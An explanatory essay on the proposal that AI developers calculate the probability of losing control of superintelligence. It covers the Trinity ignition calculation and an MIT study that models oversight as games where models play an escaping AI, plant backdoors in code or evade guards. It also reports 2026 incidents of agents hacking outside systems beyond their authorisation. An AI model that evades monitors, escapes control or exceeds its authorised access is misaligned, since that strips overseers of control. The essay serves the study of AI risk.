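# Requiring AI developers to calculate the probability of losing control of advanced systems before release

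## What developers would be asked to calculate

On 10 May 2025 the Guardian published a call by Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for the companies building superintelligence to calculate the probability that people will lose control of it. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that surpasses humans in all intellectual respects. Tegmark modelled his proposal on the estimate physicists made before the first atomic test of the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

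PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats Tegmark's demand that companies calculate, before releasing a system, "the probability that we will lose control over it". Saying that they feel good about the system would not be enough: "They have to calculate the percentage." Tegmark also wanted several companies to agree on a standard method and each apply it, because he thought a shared result would create political pressure to comply. He did not say what probability should prevent a release. Seven months later he told Fortune (2025) that he would like "an FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, under which companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. This demand is slightly different, because a company might convince the experts without calculating a percentage.

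The question reached many more people in September 2026. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied in public that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, but gave no calculation for that figure. Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings from more senior people since 2023, and said that reach and the political moment set this one apart. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate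 breaks containment*. It probably drew more attention because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and because AI agents had hacked into outside systems during tests that summer.

### What counts as losing control

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems "come to operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". Tegmark helped plan and write it, so its wording is a fair guide to what he wants companies to estimate.

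The definition covers both AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to contain them and people passively giving control away. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, described something like the passive route in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, saying that "we are handing over more and more power to it" as AI automates more of the economy. This can happen without deception or escape, so a calculation that covers only escapes will miss it.

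Misuse differs from loss of control because someone who uses an AI system to attack a power grid still controls the system, and the harm comes from what that person wants. To test for misuse, Song and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmful task with and without the AI. For loss of control, they would have developers assess whether a system can evade oversight, persuade people, acquire money and computing power, carry out cyberattacks or do AI research, and then how often and why it uses such abilities against its developer's wishes. Some cases could involve both. A person could deliberately set a capable system loose, which would begin as misuse and then become loss of control.

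A contained incident also does not meet the definition of losing control, although the term is often used for such incidents. The Los Angeles Times wrote of a sharp rise in "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026 and gave the example of about 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into another company. The agents acted outside what OpenAI had authorised, but OpenAI then paused training of a powerful model and promised to monitor its agents more closely, steps a company can take only while it still has control. A count of such incidents may be useful evidence about the probability of losing control, even though the incidents are not themselves losses of control.

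Extinction is a possible consequence of losing control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, distinguished between the two in a statement that Axios quoted. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and if that happens, "then most people could die".

### Why P(doom) is a different quantity

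P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all, and it is one: it takes in terrorists with AI-designed pathogens as well as systems that slip beyond human control. The Compton constant is narrower. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper that Tegmark co-wrote, use the name for the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. The name honours the physicist Arthur Compton, who features in the story of the atmospheric calculation. The Compton constant assumes that the superintelligence exists, whereas a P(doom) has to allow for the chance that nobody builds one in time. Roughly:

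P(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × Compton constant × P(catastrophe, if control is lost) + P(catastrophe by other routes)

Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade, puts the Compton constant at 40%, and thinks there is a 50% chance that losing control ends in catastrophe. Leaving aside other routes to catastrophe, her P(doom) for the decade is 10%. A colleague who is certain that superintelligence will arrive within the decade and that losing control of it would be catastrophic reaches the same P(doom) with a Compton constant of 10%. The two researchers have the same P(doom) even though their estimates of the Compton constant, which Tegmark wants companies to calculate, differ by a factor of four.

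Even specialists can easily confuse estimates of losing control with estimates of bad outcomes in general. Engels and colleagues list 10–20% as the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of the chance that a superintelligence escapes. In 2025, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could happen even if humans kept control.

### Four things an estimate has to fix

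Developers can calculate "the probability of losing control" only after someone defines the event and specifies the system, the period and the conditions of use. The statements of September 2026 show what happens when these are left unspecified.

The probability would depend on which system a developer assessed. In his full reply, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Coxon likewise said on CNN that there was no risk of extinction at present, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. A developer could therefore truthfully report a tiny probability for the model it is about to sell while its own staff fear a large one for a successor. Tegmark's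 demand concerns superintelligence, so a company would have to decide whether its model qualifies before calculating anything, and that decision may well be harder to police than the calculation.

The predicted event also varied. Hubinger spoke of AI killing all humans. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* reported that his colleague Samuel Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", a broader category. Coxon said in a later interview that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027. That claim is about control, and its timeline is much shorter than that of his claim about extinction.

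Time periods are easy to misstate. The Los Angeles Times gave Hubinger's figure as a risk "within the next decade" in its article but "this decade" in the summary above it. Counted from September 2026, the first period ends in 2036 and the second around 2030. Safety standards in other industries specify the unit of time. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of one in 100,000 per hour for fatalities in aircraft and one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor core.

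Their own paper has a formula for moving between periods. The Compton constant, as they define it, is the risk in one instance of oversight, where a chain of AI systems, each supervising a stronger one, has to hold. If such instances recur at an interval τ, and any failure is permanent, the probability of still having control after a time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

where p is the Compton constant. Let each release of a new model count as one instance, with a 1% chance of losing control, and let the developer release four models a year. The risk is then 1% per release, 3.9% per year and 33% per decade. All three describe the same danger, and a company that wanted to reassure people would know which to print. Engels and colleagues also derive a half-life, the time after which the chance of still having control has dropped to one half. Here it is about 17 years. With monthly releases it would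 be under six, which is why they treat the frequency of the risk as something that policy could reduce alongside its size.

The conversion assumes that every release carries the same risk, independently of the others, but either assumption could be wrong. Later models will presumably be more capable, which may raise the risk per release. The 1% might also reflect the developer's doubt about whether its safety method works at all. If the method would either keep every release safe or fail at the first one, the risk over the decade is still 1%. A figure of 1% per release could therefore mean anything from 1% to 33% per decade, or more, until the developer explains what the doubt is about.

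The last part of the calculation is the conditions of use, which are easily forgotten. A model that runs under close monitoring with no internet access poses a different risk from the same model with a company's passwords and permission to act alone. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to copy and run no longer controls these conditions. They also include the organisation itself. Song and colleagues point out that when a company finds worrying behaviour in its system, the risk depends partly on whether staff can raise the problem with senior leadership. Use also begins before release. The hacks of summer 2026 took place during testing, so a calculation that covered only the period after launch would have left them out.

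In a complete request, a developer would be asked to calculate, for example, the probability that a named version of a model will come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The calculation would apply to the model running on the developer's own servers with stated tools and monitoring, and would cover the period from the start of internal testing to one year after release.

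### Three things a percentage can mean

If a developer answers that request with "2%", the figure could be an observed frequency, the output of a model, or a degree of belief, and each deserves a different kind of trust.

An observed frequency is the number of times an outcome occurs out of a number of trials. Engels and colleagues measured such frequencies in an experiment where one language model plays an AI trying to escape from its company, another plays the monitor trying to stop it, and a third narrates events and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. They ran 50 games for each pairing of players and recorded who won. Anyone can repeat the experiment and check the count, but it only covers escapes in a story, and the researchers acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. There are no trials for real superintelligence, and a single failure could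 leave no chance to try again.

A model's output follows from its assumptions and measured inputs. Engels and colleagues fitted curves to their game results, relating a system's general ability to its skill at escaping or guarding, and then computed how often oversight would succeed against a much stronger system. At the ability gap they chose for illustration, the success rates range from 9.4% in the escape game to 51.7% in a game where a judge has to pick the honest side of a debate. Nobody observed these rates, which depend on the curves being accurate. The advantage of such a model over a bare opinion is that critics can challenge its assumptions one by one.

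A degree of belief is how likely a person thinks something is, given everything they know. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, which he made clear with the words "I personally think". Some coverage dropped this qualification, including a summary in The Korea Times that attributed the estimate to Anthropic. Such beliefs are still evidence, particularly when they come from people who work on the systems, but two informed people can hold very different ones without either making an arithmetical mistake. Axios noted that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders interpret it as they would a failure rate for an aircraft.

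Tegmark insists on calculation, which seems to mean that developers must get the probability from a model and not from belief alone. But a model of how control might fail needs inputs, and where no one has measured an input, someone has to supply a belief. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the final percentage depends on such beliefs.

Supporters of a mandatory number argue that a technology with such high stakes should meet a quantitative standard, as aircraft and reactors do. Analysts who work on methods for estimating risk say developers can build an estimate by splitting the loss of control into steps and giving each a probability. Sceptics reply that nobody can justify a probability for an event without precedent, and that requiring one would make guesswork look precise. Lawmakers and developers have so far mostly tied safeguards to the results of tests on a model's abilities,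 without stating an overall probability.

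## The argument for requiring a number

Supporters of a mandatory number, especially Tegmark, make four arguments. Outsiders can check a stated figure. Whoever imposes a risk should have to show that it is acceptable. Aircraft and nuclear reactors already have to meet numerical standards. And similar figures from several companies could persuade governments to agree on international rules. Tegmark also cites the calculation physicists made before Trinity, the first atomic test. Their reasoning is well documented, but the famous odds associated with it have a much weaker source.

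### A figure that other people can check

A company that says it feels good about a system gives outsiders nothing to test. If it says the risk is 1%, they can ask how it got that number. Suppose it multiplied a 10% chance that a model will try to switch off its monitoring during the year by a 10% chance that the monitoring fails if it does. A researcher outside the company might accept the first estimate but reject the second, because she has defeated the same kind of monitor in half her attempts. On her figures the risk is 5%. She and the company now disagree only about how often the monitor fails, which they can investigate by experiment.

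Parts of such an estimate can also turn out wrong long before any catastrophe. If the developer predicts that its monitor will miss one attempt in ten and it actually misses four in ten, the error helps everyone judge how far to trust the rest of the calculation.

Developers might benefit too. Song and colleagues write that current ways of measuring AI risk are generally not standardised, repeatable or precise, and that better ones would reduce the need for large safety margins. A company that could show its risk was low would have less reason to hold a model back.

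All of this depends on the company publishing its calculations. A bare "1%" is no easier to check than a good feeling about the system, and it may be worse because it sounds as though somebody has already checked it. Much of the benefit comes from writing down the steps, and would remain even if nobody multiplied their probabilities together. But multiplying them does add a test of consistency, because a company that admits each of its safeguards is imperfect would have to show how the total risk can still be negligible.

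### Who has to show that the risk is acceptable

In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that AI companies should take responsibility for rigorously calculating whether a superintelligence will evade human control. The "FDA for AI" he wants would also put the burden on companies, because critics would not have to prove harm first. The developer chose to build the system, expects to profit from it and holds the test results, while the people who would suffer from a loss of control did not choose the risk and cannot measure it.

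The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, because missing evidence favours release if critics have to prove danger but counts against it if developers have to prove safety. Song and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the *International AI Safety Report*. Early precautions against a new risk may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared or make precautions impossible.

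Atomic scientists heard a version of this argument in 1946, when the United States was preparing to explode a bomb under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures, wrote to Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division of the wartime bomb project. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he feared that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He wrote that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak to an outsider. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned how flimsy the argument for safety had been.

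Placing the burden of proof on developers doesn't by itself require them to give a percentage. A developer could offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But "safe enough" implies some level of risk, and a regulator comparing two safety cases will probably eventually ask how likely each one is to be wrong.

### The comparison with aircraft and reactors

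Engels and colleagues did their work because researchers had mostly offered qualitative guarantees for schemes in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, while US regulators set numerical limits for aircraft and reactors. Advocates see no good reason to apply a looser standard to AI, since a loss of control over superintelligence could affect everyone, while a plane crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground.

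Engineers in these industries use probabilistic risk assessment. They split a possible accident into events, give each event a probability, and combine the probabilities to estimate the chance of the accident. Song and colleagues list this method among structured techniques that specialists use in fields such as nuclear safety and aircraft flight control but have not yet widely applied to AI. They add that such techniques were crucial in past debates over ozone depletion and smoking.

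The comparison is good evidence that numerical standards can work where engineers have records of failed parts and hours flown. It is weaker evidence that they would work for superintelligence, which nobody has operated. Advocates can still use it to rebut the claim that requiring a number from an industry is strange.

### Agreement between companies

Tegmark told The Guardian that a consensus between companies on the Compton constant would create the "political will" to agree global safety regimes. He had reason to look for a new source of pressure. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, published an open letter calling for a pause in building powerful AI. More than 33,000 people signed it, but the companies kept building. At a government summit in Paris shortly before Tegmark's interview, JD Vance, the US vice-president, said the AI future would not be won by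 "hand-wringing about safety".

Politicians can easily dismiss a campaigner's estimate, and they can dismiss one company's estimate as publicity or an attempt to slow down its rivals. They would find it harder to ignore a high estimate that several competitors reached separately, since all of them would prefer a low one. Competitors sometimes cooperate on safety. Song and colleagues cite Boeing and Airbus, which work together on aviation safety information and standards, and suggest that AI developers may find it in their own interest to share risk thresholds, the levels of risk that demand specific action.

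There is currently no agreement to build on. Engels and colleagues write that Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton put the Compton constant high enough to make loss of control the default outcome, while Yann LeCun considered it negligible. They take this spread as a reason to work on better estimates, which seems fair, but better estimates might not converge. If one company published 0.01% and another 40%, a government could reasonably conclude that nobody knows, or adopt the figure that suited it. Agreement could also mislead, because companies that share a method will tend to share its errors. This is the most speculative of the four arguments because it is an untested prediction about politics.

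### Support beyond Tegmark

The idea of estimating the probability of losing control has broader support in the Singapore Consensus. Its planning committee included Tegmark and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contributed as individuals. For research on loss of control, the Consensus recommends taking the most promising control strategies and "attempting to quantify their success probability".

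They address this recommendation to researchers and do not make it a condition of release, since they limited the document to technical research and left out policy. A strategy's chance of success is also different from the chance of keeping control. Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards that each work 90% of the time. Both will fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same weakness defeats both. Measuring each safeguard separately would not show which figure is right.

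The recommendation is also not independent of Tegmark, since the only example Song and colleagues give is the paper by his own group. Still, the list of contributors suggests that many specialists, including some inside the companies, consider the quantity worth estimating. It does not show whether they would want the law to require an estimate.

### The nitrogen calculation

The fear behind the Trinity precedent dates from 1942. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, published the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described how it began. At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if the bomb made enough of them fuse, the heat might make others fuse too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer,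 who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked out whether nitrogen nuclei, whose electric charges push them apart, could get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller later assigned the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski, at Los Alamos.

The best-known account of the calculation is a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. It may not match exactly what the physicists had written down in July 1945, but the reasoning was probably similar.

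They treated the problem as a balance of energy. A reaction spreads only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Fusion produces energy in the form of fast-moving fragments, which collide with other particles and keep the air hot. Some of this energy passes to electrons, which radiate it away when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and does nothing to sustain the reaction. The physicists compared the two rates at each temperature T, which gave them a safety factor:

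S(T) = energy radiated away per second / energy produced by fusion per second

If S is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch, giving a target area of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They treated every reaction as the kind that produces magnesium and a helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They assumed that all this energy went first to other nuclei, where it would do most to keep the fusion going.

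Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. In a comment printed in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that the ratio of losses to gains drops to about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature, which the physicists found a bit uncomfortably low. That temperature is around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees Celsius, which Wellerstein notes was far beyond the reach of any weapon they were contemplating.

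A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume, because energetic particles would escape from a small one before giving up their energy. The physicists considered a sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres. Heating it to 10 MeV would take all the energy from the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, and they thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. A hot region of that size would also lose energy as electrons transferred energy to passing light, a process called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton.

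Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, which concludes that no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions "is likely to be started". The end of the report is more guarded, allowing for a remote possibility that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. It describes further work as highly desirable because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking.

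According to Wellerstein, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, to redo the analysis from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusions. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a third calculation, done at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which Batzel directed. By then experimenters had measured the nitrogen reaction at energies close to those at which the nuclei can touch. Batzel's staff nevertheless assumed a target area five times the geometric one, and began with an explosion of 375 megatons released in a fraction of a microsecond. The reactions in the air stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the explosion's energy. Batzel called it "completely impossible" for either the atmosphere or the sea to sustain such a reaction.

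This history supports the argument about checking. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote down their assumptions, so later physicists could replace guesses with measurements and see whether the answer changed.

### Where the odds came from

Neither the 1946 report nor Batzel's letter gives odds of igniting the atmosphere. The Guardian puts them at "slightly less" than one in three million. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give odds of less than 3 in 100,000, about 90 times higher. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, gives three in a million in *The Doomsday Machine*. "One in three million" and "three in one million" are easy to confuse, though they differ by a factor of nine, and the figure from Engels and colleagues may be Ellsberg's with a zero missing.

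The odds come from a 1959 interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck for the magazine American Weekly. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction to be "slightly less" than one in three million. She also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". "Slightly less" reads more like a comparison with a limit Compton had set beforehand than the result of a calculation. If so, one in three million was the most risk he would accept rather than an estimate of the actual risk.

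In November 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the story in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. In the 1991 interview he added that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones, so the question was never settled in Compton's mind.

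Bethe had an interest in ending the discussion, and his statements had become more certain over time. According to Time, he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition of the atmosphere or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down concerns that had lingered in 1945. Teller's letter to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 supports this. Teller dismissed the danger from a hydrogen bomb, but wrote that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

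Compton may well have quoted some odds to Buck, but the evidence for the figure is too weak for it to serve as an example of a catastrophic risk that somebody successfully calculated. The figure comes from a magazine interview fourteen years after the event, a leading participant disputed it, and the physicists' report contains no calculation that would produce it.

### Why a margin is not a probability

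The safety factor of 1.6 means that, on the physicists' assumptions, losses exceed gains by 60% at the worst temperature. To turn this into a probability, someone has to say how wrong the assumptions might be. If a bomb could heat the air to that temperature, then

P(ignition) = P(the calculation overstates the true ratio by a factor of more than 1.6)

A physicist might take 1.6 as her best estimate of the margin and assume that her errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If her typical error, meaning one standard deviation, is a factor of 1.3, the chance of ignition is about 1 in 27. If it is a factor of 1.1, the chance is about 1 in 2.4 million. The two results differ only because she trusts her inputs more in the second case.

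Neither result estimates the actual danger at Trinity, because the physicists had chosen pessimistic assumptions and no bomb could have produced the temperature. The physicists did not need a probability because they could show that ignition failed even when they exaggerated every uncertain quantity. They described the small remaining doubt in words.

### How far the precedent carries over

Konopinski and his colleagues could exaggerate the danger and still get a reassuring answer because they understood the processes involved. Nuclei have to come within a certain distance to fuse, which put a plausible upper limit on the reaction rate, and they could calculate the radiation losses from theory. AI researchers know of no such limit on how well a future system could persuade people or conceal its abilities. An AI system, unlike nitrogen, might also behave differently when it is being tested.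 Song and colleagues write that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Trinity is also a poor model for a public requirement, because the project's members raised the danger themselves and checked one another's work in secret. If Buck and Bethe both had the facts right, Compton approved the test without having seen the best calculations. Tegmark's demand for a percentage and a shared method is stricter than the process used at Trinity.

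Defenders of the analogy can reply that the precedent concerns the duty to calculate, not the method. Their case does not depend on Compton's odds, which Engels and colleagues already treat as apocryphal. When someone at Berkeley described a way the project might destroy the world, capable people analysed it using pessimistic assumptions and wrote up their reasoning so that others could repeat the work. An AI developer could be required to do the same, even though it has no equation for how its system behaves.

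This is a good answer to the objection that AI is not physics, but it supports a weaker requirement than the one Tegmark wants. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller met the duty by showing a safety margin, so a developer could claim to meet it in the same way. It might show that, even on pessimistic assumptions, a model would need many times its measured hacking skill to get past the safeguards. That might be enough for a model of limited ability, but nobody knows how to demonstrate such a margin for superintelligence. The best reason for requiring a probability is that the remaining doubt is too large to describe only in words. Tegmark told the Guardian that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and a developer with a similar result would have no safety margin to report.

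## The MIT calculation behind the proposal

The Guardian reported Tegmark's 90% figure in an article about a paper that he and three of his MIT students had released in April 2025. The paper is nearly a worked example of the calculation he wants from companies. Engels and colleagues presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so other specialists have reviewed it to some extent.

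The paper examines a plan for supervising AI systems, not any particular system. People will probably be unable to check a superintelligence's work, but they might get an AI system they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one. If that went well, they could trust the stronger system too and have it supervise the next. Researchers call it scalable oversight when weaker systems supervise stronger ones, and Engels and colleagues call the repeated version nested scalable oversight. Many leading AI companies have taken up the idea, and the MIT group wanted to estimate how often it would fail.

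### Oversight as a game

The researchers treat each act of oversight as a game between two players. "Houdini", the supervised system, tries to defeat the oversight, and the "Guard", which is usually less capable, tries to stop it. One of them always wins, and Houdini's share of the wins is the rate at which oversight fails.

To convert wins into a measure of skill, they use the Elo system, which chess organisers developed to rate players. A rating means nothing alone, but the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If the Guard has rating E_G and Houdini has rating E_H, then

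P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins 50% of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 points behind, and 1% when it is 800 points behind. The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess.

The researchers gave each language model two ratings, one for playing the Guard and one for playing Houdini, because a model could be good at one role and poor at the other. They had the models play one another in both roles and chose the ratings that best fitted the results.

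### How skill depends on general ability

These ratings cover only models that have played. To estimate how a future system would perform, the researchers had to relate a model's skill at a particular game to its general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

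They then assumed that skill depends on general ability in three phases. Below some minimum ability g₁, a player can't play at all, and small improvements make no difference, as with a toddler at a chessboard. Above g₁, skill rises in a straight line. Beyond a higher level g₂, nobody can play any better: two superintelligent players would draw every game of tic-tac-toe. If g is general ability and E(g) is skill at the game,

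E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

The slope α is the number of points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability. Real improvement may not follow a straight line, and Engels and his co-authors acknowledge that assuming it does is a simplification.

The researchers tested the idea on a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win with the right strategy. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs competed. All three phases appeared, with the weakest models often breaking the rules, those in the middle improving roughly in a straight line, and the strongest playing perfectly. A few models did not fit the pattern, and the researchers suspected that their Chatbot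 Arena ratings were misleading, because a model can win votes by writing answers that people like without being more capable.

The counting game is good evidence that the three phases can occur, but weaker evidence about deception, because nobody has worked out what perfect play at deception would look like or whether humans or AI systems are close to it.

### When a chain of guards helps

A developer that wants to supervise a system far stronger than any it trusts could have its trusted Guard supervise that system directly, or it could use a chain of n steps. The researchers space the steps evenly in general ability, so a longer chain means a smaller jump at each step. Whenever the Guard wins, the Houdini it has just supervised becomes the Guard for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step.

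If both players gain one point of game skill for each point of general ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

P(success) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

G is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D is the gap in their game skill.

For example, let G be 400 and D be 0. The final Houdini is much more capable in general, but it is only as good at escaping as the first Guard is at guarding, so in a direct contest oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each Guard faces an opponent that is 200 points ahead in general ability but 200 points behind in game skill. The Guards win each contest 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With three steps, they win each contest 82% of the time but all three only 56% of the time. With four steps, overall success falls to 52%, because the better odds in each contest don't make up for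 having to win more of them.

This example favors the Guards, because a Guard would beat a Houdini of equal general ability 91% of the time. If D is 400 instead, players of equal general ability are evenly matched, and oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 6% with two and 3% with three. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case, so adding steps can help only when Guards already have an advantage at equal general ability.

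Where the advantage is large, the benefit can be dramatic. In some of the group's simulations, a chain raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. When a game is very hard for Houdini, the best number of steps approaches

n = G × ln(10) / 400

This is about 2 for a gap of 400 points and about 9 for a gap of 1,500.

If D stays at 0 while G doubles to 800, the formula's best possible success rate rises from 58% to 88%, even though the final system is much more capable. This is because a Houdini that needs 800 extra points of general ability just to match the first Guard must be bad at escaping for its ability, and the weaker Houdinis along the way are even worse. The success rate therefore depends on how much of a future system's intelligence turns into skill at evading supervision, as well as on how intelligent the system is.

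### Results from four oversight games

The researchers chose four games and ran most of their experiments between 20 February and 20 April 2025, using 14 language models that ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to the then-current version of GPT-4o.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the hidden killer among them and vote it out before it eliminates nearly all of them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge that can't see the source text decides which is correct. In Backdoor Code, one model puts a hidden fault into a computer program, and another decides whether the program contains one. Wargames is the simulated escape from an AI company, with a third model as referee.

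For each game, the group fitted lines to the ratings, extended them, and calculated how often a chain would succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The calculation uses the number of steps that gives the Guards the best chance.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% | 86.5% |
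| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate's higher figure, 51.7%, is barely better than guessing, because a judge that chose at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins. Engels and colleagues write in an online summary that success quickly falls to zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points. This can't be true of Debate, where the paper's curve levels off near 50%.

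Success rates are low even for Mafia and Wargames, where Guards improve faster than Houdinis, because the faster improvement only helps once stronger models start serving as Guards. The early steps in the chain have to succeed before that happens.

Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern. Guards currently do better than Houdinis of equal general ability, but Houdinis gain more from each extra point of ability, so the lines eventually cross. The researchers conclude that a future model could be better at planting faults than at finding them. Another of their results makes this less certain. More capable models wrote working faults more often, but Guards found those faults just as easily as the working faults of weaker models. Once a model can produce a working fault at every attempt, its line should flatten unless it also learns to hide the faults better, whereas the calculation assumes that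 the line keeps rising.

The group advises anyone designing an oversight method to look for tasks that favour Guards from the start and in which extra ability helps Guards more than Houdinis. This implies that the Compton constant would change if a developer found a better oversight method, even if the supervised system stayed the same.

### The half-life of control

The success rates in the table apply to one complete run through the chain. A developer that keeps building new systems would need to succeed every time. If p is the chance of failure in one run and τ is the time between runs, the half-life of control (the time until the chance of still having it falls to one half) is

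t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With one run a month and a 1% risk each time, the half-life is about 69 months, or nearly six years. With a 10% risk, it is about 6.6 months.

Under the formula, a developer would need a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700 per run to have an even chance of keeping control through a century of monthly runs. With the failure rate from Wargames, the half-life is less than a third of the interval between runs. It is then no longer a useful measure, because the developer would probably lose control on the first run.

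More capable systems need not raise p if each success gives the developer a stronger Guard that it can trust. But if systems improve faster than the developer can establish trust in them, the gap between the newest systems and the trusted Guard will widen and p will rise.

### Where the 90% might come from

Tegmark told The Guardian that the 90% came from a calculation, but the main text of the paper gives no such figure for superintelligence. It presents the Compton constant as something researchers could estimate once they have applied the method to more realistic settings.

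Two results in the paper are close to Tegmark's figure of 90%, and either could be its source. Oversight fails between 86% and 91% of the time in three of the four games. The Elo formula also gives a failure rate of 91% for any single contest in which the Guard is 400 points behind in game skill. The games seem the more likely source because they involve some measurement, but any connection is an inference because the newspaper did not explain how he reached the figure.

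If the games are the source, the 90% depends heavily on the choice of a 400-point gap. The researchers use this gap as an illustration and do not claim that it separates a trusted AI system from a superintelligence. In a single contest, a Guard 200 points behind in skill fails 76% of the time, and one 800 points behind fails 99% of the time. Someone who expected a much larger gap could use the same method to get a figure close to 100%. The 90% also depends on the choice of game. Only Wargames represents an AI escaping from its developer, while a loss in Mafia means a group of players voted out the wrong people.

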